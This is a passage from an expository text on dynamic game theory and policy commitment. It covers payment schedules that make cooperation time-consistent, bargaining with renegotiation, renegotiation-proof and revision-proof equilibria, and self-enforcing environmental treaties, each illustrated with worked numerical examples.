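| Save at least 25 | 66.7 | 75 | 0.059 |
| Choose either 60 or 73 | 60 | 73 | 0.022 |

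The household cannot reach the ideal by promising to spend 75 only when its needs are high, because it would spend 75 even when they were ordinary. A fixed amount is better than free choice, but a minimum level of saving is better still because it leaves the household some room to respond to its needs. The two-option menu works because, with ordinary needs, the household slightly prefers spending 60 to spending 73, which would leave only 27 for next year. Amador and co-authors prove that some minimum level of saving is always part of the best arrangement. Whether it is enough on its own depends on how likely different needs are.

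For governments, Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough for the public to notice when a policymaker breaks them. They suggest that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. The delay would prevent surprises over short periods but would offer little protection to investments that take decades to pay off. An oil company that fears price controls, one of their examples, would still have reason not to drill. Whoever decides what counts as an emergency could also reopen the plan.

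A constitution can bind a government more tightly. Kydland and Prescott describe a majority of workers who might want a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because capitalists would then save more and wages would rise. But once the capital exists, the workers would gain by seizing it, so the protection lasts only if the constitution is hard enough to amend or ignore.

Delegation has a similar weakness. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the quadratic example, a banker who gives the inflation term four times its normal weight chooses inflation of k/4 instead of k, and society's loss falls from 2k² to about 1.06k². Such a banker would also offset shocks to employment less than society wants. If the government can replace the banker at will, it still faces the original temptation.

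Partial commitment can still be valuable. With *k* = 2, the loss is 4 under full commitment and 8 under none. Suppose people believe there is an 80 per cent chance that the government will keep a promise of zero inflation, and they are right. A government that breaks the promise sets inflation at 1.11, so people expect 0.22 on average. The expected loss is 4.44, so partial commitment achieves most of the gain from full commitment. But in a year when the government keeps its promise, inflation is lower than people expected, and the loss is 4.94. Breaking the promise would reduce the loss to 2.47, so the temptation to break it is greater than under a fully trusted rule, where surprise inflation would reduce the loss from 4 to 2.

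## Payments over time and continual re-bargaining

If no court or constitution can hold the parties to a plan, they may still keep it by changing when each gets paid. In the two-year project, A collects a benefit of 1 in the first year and B bears a cost of 0.2. The original bargain gives B all of the second year's money, but when the parties bargain again in the second year, they split that money equally. If instead A pays B 0.5 in the first year and they plan an equal split from the outset, A's total is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B's is −0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8, the same as in the original bargain. When they bargain again in the second year, they choose the split they had planned.

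### Paying each party as its claim shrinks

The mathematician Leon Petrosyan turned this idea into a general method. Rettieva's *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems* traces the method to a 1979 work by Petrosyan and Danilov, who called the schedule of payments an *imputation distribution procedure*. An imputation divides the total payoff so that every party gets at least what it could get alone.

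Let ξᵢ(t) be party *i*'s entitlement at date *t*, meaning what the agreed rule gives it when the parties apply the rule to the problem that remains at that date. Without discounting, the party should receive the amount by which its entitlement falls,

βᵢ(t) = ξᵢ(t) − ξᵢ(t+1).

With a discount factor of δ, this becomes

βᵢ(t) = ξᵢ(t) − δξᵢ(t+1).

From any date onward, the discounted payments add up to

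[ξᵢ(t) − δξᵢ(t+1)] + δ[ξᵢ(t+1) − δξᵢ(t+2)] + … = ξᵢ(t),

because every term after the first cancels, as long as the discounted entitlement shrinks to zero in the distant future. The payments still to come are therefore always worth exactly what a new application of the rule would give. In continuous time, with a discount rate of ρ, the payment is

βᵢ(t) = ρξᵢ(t) − dξᵢ(t)/dt.

This is how a savings account pays out: the party receives the interest on its balance plus any reduction in the balance itself.

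The parties do not need outside money if the rule always divides the whole of the remaining payoff. The entitlements then add up to that payoff at every date, so the payments add up to what the parties jointly earn in the current period. In the project, A's entitlement falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first year, so A should keep 0.5 of the 1 it collects and pay B the other 0.5. B's entitlement falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so B should end the year with 0.3, which is what it has left from A's payment after its cost of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the original bargain is worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B, and A should pay B 0.45.

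But if A and B can pay each other in the first year, they have more agreements to choose from, and Nash's rule no longer selects the original one. It divides the total of 1.8 equally, which requires A to pay 0.6. The payment of 0.5 preserves a division that they would not have chosen if they had thought of payments sooner.

Payments also make the exchange of favours workable. In this exchange, each party in turn bears a cost of 0.2 to give the other a benefit of 1. If whoever receives a favour pays 0.6 for it, each party gains 0.4 every year. The exchange becomes two separate purchases, so A enters the second year owing no favour that it could refuse to return.

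The timing of payments within each year still matters. If A can take its benefit and then refuse to pay, B faces the original problem over a shorter period. A can limit what B could lose by paying in small instalments as the work proceeds.

Sometimes a party must pay before it has received anything. Suppose B incurs a cost of 0.2 in the first year that brings A a benefit of 1 in the second, B cannot then withhold the benefit, and there is no other money to divide. Nash's rule gives each of them 0.4 in total. A's entitlement in the second year is the full 1, so the formula gives A a first-year payment of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. This means A must pay B 0.6 in the first year, before the benefit arrives, which it cannot do without savings or credit.

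Rettieva also mentions a condition, proposed by David Yeung, that protects the parties if cooperation collapses unexpectedly. The two-year project gives this protection with the 0.5 payment. If the parties stop dealing with each other after the first year, A has gained 0.5 and B has gained 0.3. Without the payment, B would have lost 0.2.

Petrosyan and Yeung propose a different schedule for an agreement that lasts T years without discounting. Let Wᵢ(t) be what party *i* would get from date *t* onward without cooperation, and gᵢ its total gain from the agreement at the start. They set

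βᵢ(t) = gᵢ/T − dWᵢ(t)/dt.

The party receives its gain in equal instalments, plus an amount equal to the fall in what it could get alone. At date *t* its remaining payments are worth Wᵢ(t) + (1 − t/T)gᵢ, which is never less than the Wᵢ(t) it could get alone, so it never prefers to leave. But the payments may not match the money that comes in. If A and B get nothing without cooperation, the schedule gives A 0.5 and B 0.4 each year. The project yields only 0.8 in the first year, so they would have to borrow 0.1. After repaying it they would have 0.9 to divide in the second year. Neither would want to walk out, but B would have a reason to renegotiate, because a new Nash bargain would give them 0.45 each.

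No payment schedule stops a party from changing its actions while it collects its payments. Petrosyan and Yeung prove that the parties can still sustain the efficient path as an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by departing from it. They assume that payoffs vary continuously with the date and the state, so the others can end cooperation soon after a departure, before it has brought much benefit.

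### Three countries and one pollutant

Petrosjan and Zaccour (2003), in *Time-consistent Shapley value allocation of pollution cost reduction*, apply the method to countries that share the cost of reducing a pollutant. They allocate the total cost using the *Shapley value*, which charges each country the average of what it adds to the cost over all the orders in which the countries could join the agreement. Benchekroun and Taherkhani (2013), in *Adaptation and the Allocation of Pollution Reduction Costs*, give formulas for a version of the model in which each unit of pollution always does the same yearly damage, and illustrate them with a three-country example.

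Suppose that three countries, Hill, Plain and Coast, would each emit 10 units a year without any cuts, and that a country pays *a*²/2 a year to cut its emissions by *a* units. Pollution decays at 5 per cent a year, and all three countries discount at 5 per cent a year. The lasting damage from one unit of emissions has a present value of 1 to Hill, 2 to Plain and 3 to Coast. Acting alone, each country counts only its own damage, so Hill cuts 1 unit a year, Plain cuts 2 and Coast cuts 3. Their total cost is lowest if each cuts 6. Pollution starts at 480 units, the level at which it would stay without an agreement. The table shows each country's costs, including damage, as the constant yearly amount with the same present value.

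| Yearly cost | Hill | Plain | Coast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 48.5 | 98.0 | 148.5 | 295 |
| Agreement without payments | 54.0 | 90.0 | 126.0 | 270 |
| Agreement with Shapley payments | 41.1 | 89.8 | 139.1 | 270 |

Without payments, Hill would refuse, because it would do as much of the work as Coast and get a third of the benefit. Under the schedule, Coast pays 13.1 a year, of which Hill receives 12.9 and Plain 0.2. No pair would gain by leaving together either. Plain and Coast together save 17.6 a year inside the agreement, but would save only 6.5 by cooperating without Hill.

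Coast's yearly payments give Hill a reason to stay in the agreement. A single payment of 262 at the start would have the same present value, but once Hill had received it, staying would cost Hill 5.5 a year more than leaving. The yearly payments are constant in this example because the savings from cooperation do not depend on how much pollution has accumulated. If damage rose faster than pollution, the payments would generally change from year to year.

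The schedule follows the Shapley value of the remaining problem, which a country can change. Suppose Coast builds sea walls that reduce its damage by a third. The total yearly cost of the agreement falls by 37.5, leaving aside the cost of the walls. But Coast now has less to gain from cooperation and contributes less, so Hill's cost rises from 41.1 to 44.3 and Plain's from 89.8 to 94.1. Benchekroun and Taherkhani prove that, under this rule, a fall in one country's damage always raises the costs of all the others. Some countries can lose even when damage falls in every country.

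### When the parties cannot pay each other

The method works only if payoffs are *transferable*, meaning that one party can give up a unit of payoff and another gains a whole unit. Otherwise, adding up the countries' costs makes little sense, and there may be nothing to pay with. If A's first-year benefit from the project were cleaner air, it would not give A 0.5 to hand to B. *Cooperation in a dynamic setting* considers such an agreement, in which the benefits arrive at the end as a cleaner environment that the countries cannot redistribute.

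Parties may be able to trade something other than money. Rettieva describes fishery models in which an authority moves the boundary between two fleets' waters, giving one fleet more space in proportion to how far the other has departed from the agreed catch. But this again requires an outside enforcer.

If the parties have nothing suitable to trade, they can change the weights on each other's payoffs over the life of the agreement. Yeung and Petrosyan, in *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games*, do this for problems that involve chance. They want an agreement to be *subgame consistent*, meaning that the principle the parties adopted at the start must still hold at every later stage, in any state that chance and their earlier cooperation may have produced. The principle might be Nash's rule, or a rule that all parties gain in proportion to what they would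 get alone.

Yeung and Petrosyan work backwards from the last stage, where the parties choose weights under which the principle holds. At each earlier stage, the parties take the resulting later payoffs as given and choose new weights. The resulting plan is efficient only among plans that satisfy the principle at every stage. Full efficiency would require constant weights, which often fail to keep every party in the agreement, and Yeung and Petrosyan consider cooperation more important than full efficiency.

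Under this approach, the two-year project does not go ahead, because B foresees an equal split in the second year and refuses the project.

### Bargains that allow for later bargains

Sorger, in *Recursive Nash bargaining over a productive asset* (2006), builds the later bargains into Nash's own rule. Two parties share an asset such as a fish stock, and may discount at different rates. They bargain in every period, and if they fail to agree, they act separately for that period and bargain again in the next. Let Vᵢ(x) be what party *i* expects from all future bargains when the stock is *x*. In each period, the parties choose the actions that maximise the product of their gains, where party *i*'s gain is

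[uᵢ + δᵢVᵢ(x′)] − [uᵢ⁰ + δᵢVᵢ(x⁰)].

If the parties agree, party i's current payoff is uᵢ and the next stock is x′. If they do not, the payoff is uᵢ⁰ and the next stock is x⁰. The functions Vᵢ must match the bargains the parties later make. Nobody can then upset the plan by asking for a new bargain, because the plan already includes every later bargain.

Bargaining in every period also avoids fixing one set of weights for parties with different discount rates. Rettieva reports that in a fishery model by Breton and Keoula, weights taken from a single Nash bargain give one party the entire benefit of cooperation.

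Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí (2021), in *A time consistent dynamic bargaining procedure in differential games with heterogeneous discounting*, extend Sorger's solution to continuous time. The parties can return to the table immediately, so a disagreement lasts only an instant. Let *u* be the actions they might agree on, u⁰ their actions during a disagreement, Lᵢ the flow of payoff to party *i*, and f the rate at which the stock changes. Party *i*'s gain from cooperating for one more instant is then proportional to

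Gᵢ = Lᵢ(x, u) − Lᵢ(x, u⁰) + Vᵢ′(x)[f(x, u) − f(x, u⁰)],

its extra payoff now plus the value to it of the change in the stock. The parties choose *u* to maximise G₁G₂, or a product in which each gain is raised to the power of that party's bargaining strength.

Each bargain improves on a brief disagreement, but the whole series may not improve on never cooperating. Suppose that next year A and B can each irrigate their land alone, which is worth 4 to each, or share a pump, which is worth 10 in total. This year B can spend 1 to block A's ditch, which would leave A with nothing if they don't share the pump. If they will never cooperate, B has no reason to block the ditch, and each gets 4. But if they expect to bargain over the pump and split the gain equally, B does better by blocking the ditch. With the ditch open, the gain is 2 and each gets 5. With the ditch blocked, they start from 0 and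 4, so B gets 7, or 6 after paying for the blockage, and A gets 3, which is less than if they never cooperated.

They can also bargain this year about leaving the ditch open. Starting from 3 and 6, they agree that A will pay B 1.5, which leaves A with 3.5 and B with 6.5. At every step, both do better by agreeing than by not agreeing, but A still ends up with less than the 4 it would have had if bargaining were impossible.

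### When disagreement ends cooperation

A would be safe if a single disagreement ended cooperation for good. Both parties would then compare any agreement with getting 4 each, and would settle on 5 each. *An agreeable collusive equilibrium in differential games with asymmetric players* (Castañer, Marín Solano and Ribas Marí, 2020) uses this threat. The parties can still bargain again at every moment, but they measure their gains against what they would get without cooperation from then on.

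As Marín-Solano shows, each party's weight is its bargaining power divided by its gain, as in a single Nash bargain, but the gain now depends on the state *x*:

λᵢ(x) = ηᵢ/[Vᵢ(x) − Wᵢ(x)].

Here Vᵢ is party *i*'s remaining payoff under the agreement and Wᵢ is its payoff if cooperation ends. A party that is close to preferring to leave has a very large weight, which shifts the agreement in its favour before it reaches that point. If the solution exists, it is therefore agreeable, meaning that every party does at least as well by staying as by leaving, whatever state they reach.

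The parties may not believe the threat. In the irrigation example, if B has blocked the ditch, A loses 3 by refusing to share the pump, and B loses 3 as well. Marín-Solano notes that the threat is credible only if the parties cannot negotiate again after a disagreement, but in practice they often can. The solution with brief disagreements does not need this assumption, but it may leave a party worse off than it would be without cooperation.

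Weights that depend on the state also make the calculation harder. *Time-Consistent Equilibria in a Differential Game Model with Time Inconsistent Preferences* (Marín-Solano, 2014) points out that such weights make the group's preferences time-inconsistent even if its members share a constant discount rate, because the group's aims shift with the state. The calculation must therefore treat the group at each date as a separate player, like the successive selves of a sophisticated planner.

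### One pollution problem under four arrangements

The earlier model, in which a country values yearly emissions E at ln E, shows how far these arrangements can differ. Suppose country 1 discounts at 1 per cent a year, country 2 discounts at 6 per cent, and pollution decays at 4 per cent. Each unit of pollution does 0.05 of damage a year to country 1 and 0.2 to country 2. The present value of the damage from a unit emitted today is then 0.05/(0.01 + 0.04) = 1 for country 1 and 0.2/(0.06 + 0.04) = 2 for country 2. The countries cannot pay each other and have equal bargaining power. The table shows their yearly emissions and the present value of each country's gain over never cooperating.

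| Arrangement | Emissions, country 1 | Emissions, country 2 | Gain, country 1 | Gain, country 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights at every date | 0.33 | 0.33 | −26.5 | 21.0 | −5.5 |
| Bargaining, brief disagreement | 0.59 | 0.20 | 17.8 | 8.6 | 26.4 |
| Bargaining, permanent disagreement | 0.51 | 0.25 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 19.6 |

In the second row, the countries maximise the unweighted sum of their payoffs at every date, knowing that they will do the same at later dates. The plan is consistent, but the total payoff is lower than if they had never cooperated. Counting the lasting effects of each year's emissions, cooperation lowers country 1's payoff by about 0.27 a year and raises country 2's by about 1.26, so each year's decision looks worthwhile on its own. But country 1 is patient and values a permanent yearly loss at 100 times the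 yearly amount, while country 2 is impatient and values its permanent yearly gain at less than 17 times the yearly amount. Marín-Solano likewise reports from his earlier work that consistent cooperation can produce a lower joint payoff than no cooperation when parties discount differently.

Both forms of bargaining avoid this outcome because neither country will accept a loss. The two forms differ in how much each country fears a breakdown. Country 1 values the distant future highly, so it makes larger concessions when a breakdown would end cooperation for good. It gets a better deal when a breakdown would be brief, because it would then lose much less. If both countries discounted at the same rate, a permanent breakdown would multiply their yearly losses by the same number, and the two bargains would be identical.

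In this pollution model, the brief-disagreement bargain harms neither country, whereas it harmed A in the irrigation example. Marín-Solano shows that a country emits the same amount during a disagreement whether or not it expects talks to resume. Neither country can improve its position in the next round by behaving worse in the meantime, as B could by blocking the ditch. Marín-Solano also shows that in other models, including some with quadratic payoffs, expecting talks to resume does change how parties behave.

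If the countries could transfer payoffs, even the equal-weights arrangement would benefit both. Country 2 could pay country 1 about 0.76 a year, leaving each with a yearly gain of about 0.5, which has a present value of 50 for country 1 and 8.3 for country 2. Marín-Solano notes that payment schedules extend easily to parties with different discount rates. However, such parties also have a reason to lend to each other. The impatient one would take more now and promise to repay later, so each loan would add a commitment that must be kept.

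The bargain in the last row of the table depends on the countries emitting 1 and 0.5 units a year forever if they fail to agree, even though either could propose new talks the next day and both would gain from them.

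## Agreements that survive renegotiation

The threat to end cooperation after a breach is weak if the parties can later agree to overlook the breach. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, asked which threats would survive such renegotiation. Ordinary game theory requires only that no party would gain by abandoning a punishment alone. But if the punishment hurts everyone, they may all prefer to abandon it together.

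Suppose A and B meet in every round, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Two players might agree to cooperate until one defects and then to defect for ever. A player who breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in every later round, a loss with a present value of δ/(1 − δ) at a discount factor of δ. The threat therefore deters a breach if δ is at least ½. Once both are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone, so the plan is subgame perfect.

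After a breach, both parties would gain by resuming cooperation. If the discount factor δ is 0.8, resuming is worth 5 to each. They believed before the breach that cooperation could work, and one defection gives them little reason to think otherwise. But if both expect to resume immediately, the offender loses nothing by breaching, and the agreement fails from the first round.

### A punishment the victim wants to carry out

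The parties can make an agreement survive renegotiation by making the punishment good for the victim. After a breach, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If the offender refuses, it owes the same punishment in the next round.

Two checks show when the offender will comply, and each needs to compare only two rounds because the payoffs are the same afterwards. A party that keeps to the agreement gets 2 and then 2. If it defects, it gets 3 and then 0. It therefore has no reason to defect if

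2 + 2δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ ½.

A party that owes penance gets 0 and then 2 if it complies. If it refuses, both defect, so it gets 1 and then 0. It complies if

2δ ≥ 1, or again δ ≥ ½.

The victim gets 3 in the penance round and only 2 if it forgives the offender, so it refuses to renegotiate.

| Response to a breach | Offender's next payoffs | Victim's next payoffs | Deters a breach if | Would both prefer to forgive? |
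|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, … | δ ≥ 0.5 | Yes |
| Both defect for two rounds | 1, 1, 2, … | 1, 1, 2, … | δ ≥ 0.62 | Yes |
| One round of penance | 0, 2, 2, … | 3, 2, 2, … | δ ≥ 0.5 | No |

The penance deters a breach at the same discount factors as permanent defection, so the chance to renegotiate does not make cooperation harder for these parties to sustain. Farrell and Maskin credit this general result for the prisoner's dilemma to Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). They point out that it is unusual. It requires that the victim can hold the offender to the lowest payoff the offender can be forced to accept, while the victim does better than under cooperation.

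### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect agreement *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is better for both parties than another. The agreement with permanent defection fails because each party gets 1 a round after a breach and 2 a round without one. The agreement with penance passes because the victim prefers the penance and the offender prefers cooperation.

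Under weak renegotiation-proofness, past events can determine who gains and who loses, but they cannot leave both parties worse off than they would be under another part of the same agreement. This is stricter than subgame perfection, which lets past events lead the parties into an outcome that both want to leave. It still allows punishment, which a party that always re-optimised as if nothing had happened could never carry out, because a breach is already over when the time for punishment comes.

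For patient parties, a simple test shows which average payoffs v₁ and v₂ a weakly renegotiation-proof agreement can provide. For each party *i*, there must be a pair of actions for punishing it, aⁱ, that satisfies

cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

Here cᵢ(aⁱ) is the most that party *i* can get in one round by responding selfishly to the other's action, and gⱼ(aⁱ) is what the other party gets if both follow the punishment. In the example, an offender facing a defecting victim can get at most 1, which is less than 2, and the victim gets 3, which is more than 2. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther 2017) identifies an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof that this test is sufficient, but shows that the result still holds.

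The test excludes some divisions of the gains from cooperation. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that could share a monopoly's profits. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each must get more than a ninth of the profits. A firm with a smaller share has so little to lose that its rival could punish it only by flooding the market, which would hurt the rival too. If the firms compete on price, each needs almost a third. If they could not renegotiate, patient firms could sustain any division that gives both something.

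In some games, no punishment passes the test. Suppose two people play a version of stone–scissors–paper in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and a tie gives both 0. They could average ½ each by taking turns to win, but only ⅓ each by choosing at random. The punisher can never get more than the offender could get by responding selfishly, so a punishment that hurts the offender also hurts the punisher. The only weakly renegotiation-proof outcome is therefore ⅓ each. For almost all payoff tables, however, patient parties have at least one efficient agreement that passes the test.

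A weakly renegotiation-proof agreement always exists, because repeating an equilibrium of the single-round game satisfies the condition, which also shows how weak the condition is. In the prisoner's dilemma, "always defect" satisfies it because all its continuations are equally bad, even though the parties would want to replace it with the agreement that uses penance. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an agreement *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and none of its continuations is worse for both parties than another weakly renegotiation-proof agreement. "Always defect" fails this condition when δ is at least ½. The agreement with penance satisfies it because no feasible outcome is better for both parties than either the penance or cooperation.

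There may be no agreement that satisfies the stronger condition. For example, none exists for patient firms that compete on price. Farrell and Maskin also suspected that the condition was too demanding, since it can rule out an agreement in favour of one that the parties would later abandon.

In *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently developed similar ideas. Their *internal consistency* is the same condition as weak renegotiation-proofness, but they treat better-looking agreements from outside the set differently. For them, one internally consistent set of plans directly dominates another if some plan in the first is better for both parties than some plan in the second. A set is *consistent* if it dominates every set that dominates it, where domination can be direct or run through a chain of sets.

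The parties can then resist a tempting alternative by arguing that it is no more secure than what they have. Farrell and Maskin doubt that this argument would persuade the parties if the alternative were consistent too. A consistent set always exists. The choice of definition affects the predicted behaviour. For some intermediate discount factors in the prisoner's dilemma, Bernheim and Ray found that only cyclical plans are consistent.

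David Pearce allowed agreements to include punishments that hurt everyone. He excluded an agreement only if the parties could find another self-contained set of plans whose worst plan was better for them than some plan in the original agreement. He reasoned that forgiving a breach achieves little if the new agreement would sometimes need equally harsh punishments. Under this definition, the loss from renegotiation disappears as the parties become very patient.

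### Governments that could start afresh

A similar problem arises when a government must keep its promises to the public. Chari and Kehoe (1990), in *Sustainable Plans*, study a government that taxes savings and wages. In each period people decide how much to save, and then the government sets the taxes. A government that could commit to taxes in advance would leave savers just enough to make saving worthwhile. But once people have saved, the government would like to take all their savings and reduce the tax on work. People who expect this save nothing, so the government has to raise all its revenue from wages, and everyone is worse off.

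A *sustainable* plan specifies what the government and the public will do after every possible history of policy, in such a way that neither ever wants to depart from it. Let U_c be welfare per period under the best commitment, U_d welfare in a period when the government breaks its promise, and U_n welfare when nobody trusts it. The commitment outcome is sustainable if and only if

U_c ≥ (1 − δ)U_d + δU_n.

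The right-hand side is the average value of one profitable surprise followed by permanent distrust. Because U_c is greater than U_n, the condition holds if the government is patient enough. In Chari and Kehoe's numerical example, a discount factor of 0.1 is enough. From 0.48 upward, the government can sustain every level of welfare between U_n and U_c, so the theory no longer gives a clear prediction.

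The inflation model that illustrated Kydland and Prescott's argument works the same way. If the government has kept inflation at zero, surprise inflation lowers its loss by k²/2 once, then raises it by k² in every later period because people no longer trust the government. Zero inflation is therefore sustainable if δ is at least ⅓.

Permanent distrust has the same weakness as permanent defection. The government and the public want the same things in these models, so distrust hurts both, whereas A's penance benefited B. A government that had just broken its promise could ask for a fresh start, and everyone would benefit if people believed it. Small savers cannot negotiate with the government, but they could all come to expect the old policy again.

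### Reconsideration-proof plans

Kocherlakota's *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996) addresses this weakness. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, sets out the three conditions that a reconsideration-proof plan must meet:

- It is subgame perfect.
- Its continuation has the same value to the planner after every history.
- No other plan that meets the first two conditions has a higher value.

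If the second condition failed, a planner who had reached a bad continuation could switch to the better one that the same plan prescribes after another history. Weak renegotiation-proofness reduces to this condition when there is only one party, since one of two unequal values is always better for that party. The third condition is the counterpart of strong renegotiation-proofness.

In the inflation model, these conditions remove all the benefit of repetition. If the future is worth the same whatever the government does now, the government chooses the inflation rate that is best for the current period. People expect this, and inflation returns to *k*. A patient government can sustain zero inflation under Chari and Kehoe's definition but not under Kocherlakota's.

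Reconsideration-proofness sometimes rules out cooperation between a planner's successive selves, but not always. In the earlier example, a planner keeps maintaining a machine because any lapse would end maintenance for good. Leaving aside the benefits of past maintenance, permanent maintenance is worth 1.25 to each self and no maintenance is worth zero. A self who inherited a lapse would therefore rather start again, so the threat to end maintenance fails.

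Suppose instead that the planner can do part of the maintenance. Let *m* be the share of full maintenance that one self does, and let the next self do

m′ = 5/18 + (13/18)m.

Full maintenance continues as long as every self does it. If one self does none, the next four do 28, 48, 62 and 73 per cent of full maintenance, and the level keeps rising towards 100 per cent. The self who skips maintenance gains 0.325, net of the benefit she would have received in the next period. The lower maintenance that follows reduces her payoff by exactly 0.325, so she is no better off for skipping it.

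The next self loses nothing by carrying out this punishment, because doing less work makes up for the lower maintenance by those who follow her, and her continuation is also worth 1.25. No later self can therefore gain by acting as if the lapse had never happened. Nozawa's procedure shows that 1.25 is the highest value possible under the first two conditions, so this plan is reconsideration-proof.

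The two examples differ in whose payoff the punishment affects. A self who reduces maintenance saves the cost immediately, while an earlier self cares more about the later benefit, so the reduction can punish the earlier self without hurting the one who makes it. By contrast, a government that raises inflation after an earlier surprise suffers from that inflation itself.

The second condition also assumes that the planner has the same options after every history. If past choices have used up capital or fish, the planner cannot adopt the continuation meant for a richer history, so the values of the two continuations may differ. Later work has found planning problems with such state variables in which no reconsideration-proof plan exists.

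### Revision-proof plans

One can also ask whether the people who have to carry out a plan would agree to replace it, instead of requiring equal values. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that subgame perfection is not enough to solve Strotz's problem of consistent planning. He proposes a refinement in which a person's disagreement with her later selves and a group's temptation to renegotiate are cases of the same problem.

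Ales and Sleet (2014), in *Revision proofness*, consider a dynasty whose members make decisions one after another for ever. A revision-proof plan must withstand joint departures by several members. This requirement rules out a path if the only threats that can sustain it lead to payoffs below those of some alternative path. Permanent maintenance of the machine is not ruled out for this reason, because the threat of a gradual recovery can replace the threat to stop for good. More generally, Ales and Sleet find that in an important class of games, a careful choice of responses to departures makes many, and sometimes all, subgame-perfect paths revision-proof. Revision-proofness may therefore rule out few outcomes.

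Frug and Gavan (2025) define revision-proofness in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon* by dividing all equilibria into two groups. The parties never want to replace one revision-proof equilibrium with another, but if an equilibrium is not revision-proof, they will at some point want to replace it with one that is. This definition avoids rejecting a plan because of an alternative that the parties would later abandon.

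One example shows how the chance to revise a plan can hurt everyone. A decision-maker wants to match an unknown number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An adviser wants the decision to be ⅛ higher than the number. The adviser first learns whether the number is below 0.4 and later learns it exactly. Under the best plan, the adviser reports at the first stage whether the number is below 0.4 and then reveals nothing more.

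If the adviser reports "above 0.4", both the adviser and the decision-maker would gain from a second report on whether the number is below 0.45. But if the adviser expects that second report, the decision-maker cannot trust the first. An adviser who knows that the number is below 0.4 would like a decision of 0.325 on average. An honest report leads to a decision of 0.2, while reporting "above 0.4" and then "below 0.45" leads to 0.425, which is closer to 0.325. The only revision-proof plan is to wait until the second stage and report whether the number is below 0.25, which raises the decision-maker's expected squared error from 0.023 to 0.036.

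In another example, the adviser keeps learning, only one informative report is possible, and both parties prefer it to come later. If there is a last date, the revision-proof plan is to report then. Without a last date, reports cannot be consistently classified as revision-proof or not. Suppose that a report on day 5 is revision-proof. Then no later report can be, or the parties would want to wait for it. But if no report after day 6 is revision-proof, the parties have no acceptable alternative to reporting on day 6, so that report should be revision-proof too. If no report were revision-proof, there would be no acceptable alternative to any of them, so each should be revision-proof.

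Frug and Gavan believe that this is the first concrete case in which the classification works for every finite horizon but not for an infinite one. The contradiction remains in a variant that has a best equilibrium at the outset. Even some finite games have no revision-proof equilibrium, for example when a game has only one equilibrium and the parties would later want to replace its continuation with a better one.

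### When renegotiation has a price

Farrell and Maskin assume that the parties can talk at no cost after every round and will find any change that benefits both. If talks are costly, punishments that hurt everyone become more credible. In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.8, two rounds of mutual defection lower each party's payoff by 1.8. Each would accept talks costing up to that amount to avoid the loss, so the threat survives only if talks cost at least one party more. A punishment that hurts both equally must lower the offender's payoff by at least 1/δ, or 1.25, to deter a breach, so no such punishment works if talks cost each party less than that.

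Payments between the parties can weaken even a punishment that the victim likes. During the penance round, the offender gets 0 and the victim 3, for a total of 3, whereas cooperation would give a total of 4. Suppose the offender can pay for forgiveness, and they split the extra unit equally, as Nash's rule prescribes. The offender pays 1.5, leaving it with 0.5 and the victim with 3.5. The offender now loses only 1.5 in the round after a breach, so preventing a breach requires a discount factor of at least ⅔ instead of ½. If the victim could demand the whole extra unit, the offender would still get 0 and the punishment would be as strong as before.

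Social norms can also make forgiveness less attractive. Farrell and Maskin describe work by Peter DeMarzo in which any party may insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. A renegotiated deal then has to benefit everyone immediately and at every later date. In Asheim's related 1989 approach, a party that agrees to forgive risks being cheated, because the other can break the new deal and then demand a return to the old norm, under which the parties do not punish what happened in the meantime. These approaches allow more cooperation, but only if the parties still accept the old agreement's authority after agreeing to set it aside.

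### How many countries can sustain a treaty

No outside authority can enforce an environmental treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to examine what countries can achieve without such enforcement. In the first, the treaty's membership, its terms and the actions of non-members all depend on one another. The second is a repeated game in which the treaty must be renegotiation-proof. In both, a treaty achieves little when a great many countries share the resource.

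A simple example shows why. Suppose *N* countries can each cut pollution at a cost of *c*, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If *c* is above 1 but below *N*, no country will act alone, although all would gain *N* − *c* if everyone acted. After a breach, the offender has to cut pollution for a round while all the others stop. Each of the others then gets 1. They are willing to go through with this only if 1 is at least as much as *N* − *c*, so the treaty can last only if

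N ≤ c + 1.

The gain per country under a lasting treaty is therefore never more than 1. With a cost of 1.5, three countries could each gain 1.5 by cooperating, but they would forgive any breach, so their treaty would not last. With a cost of 199.5, a treaty among 200 countries can last, but each country's benefits are 200, so it gains only 0.5. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds the same range in a similar linear model, where three countries can be too many for some problems and 200 can be few for others.

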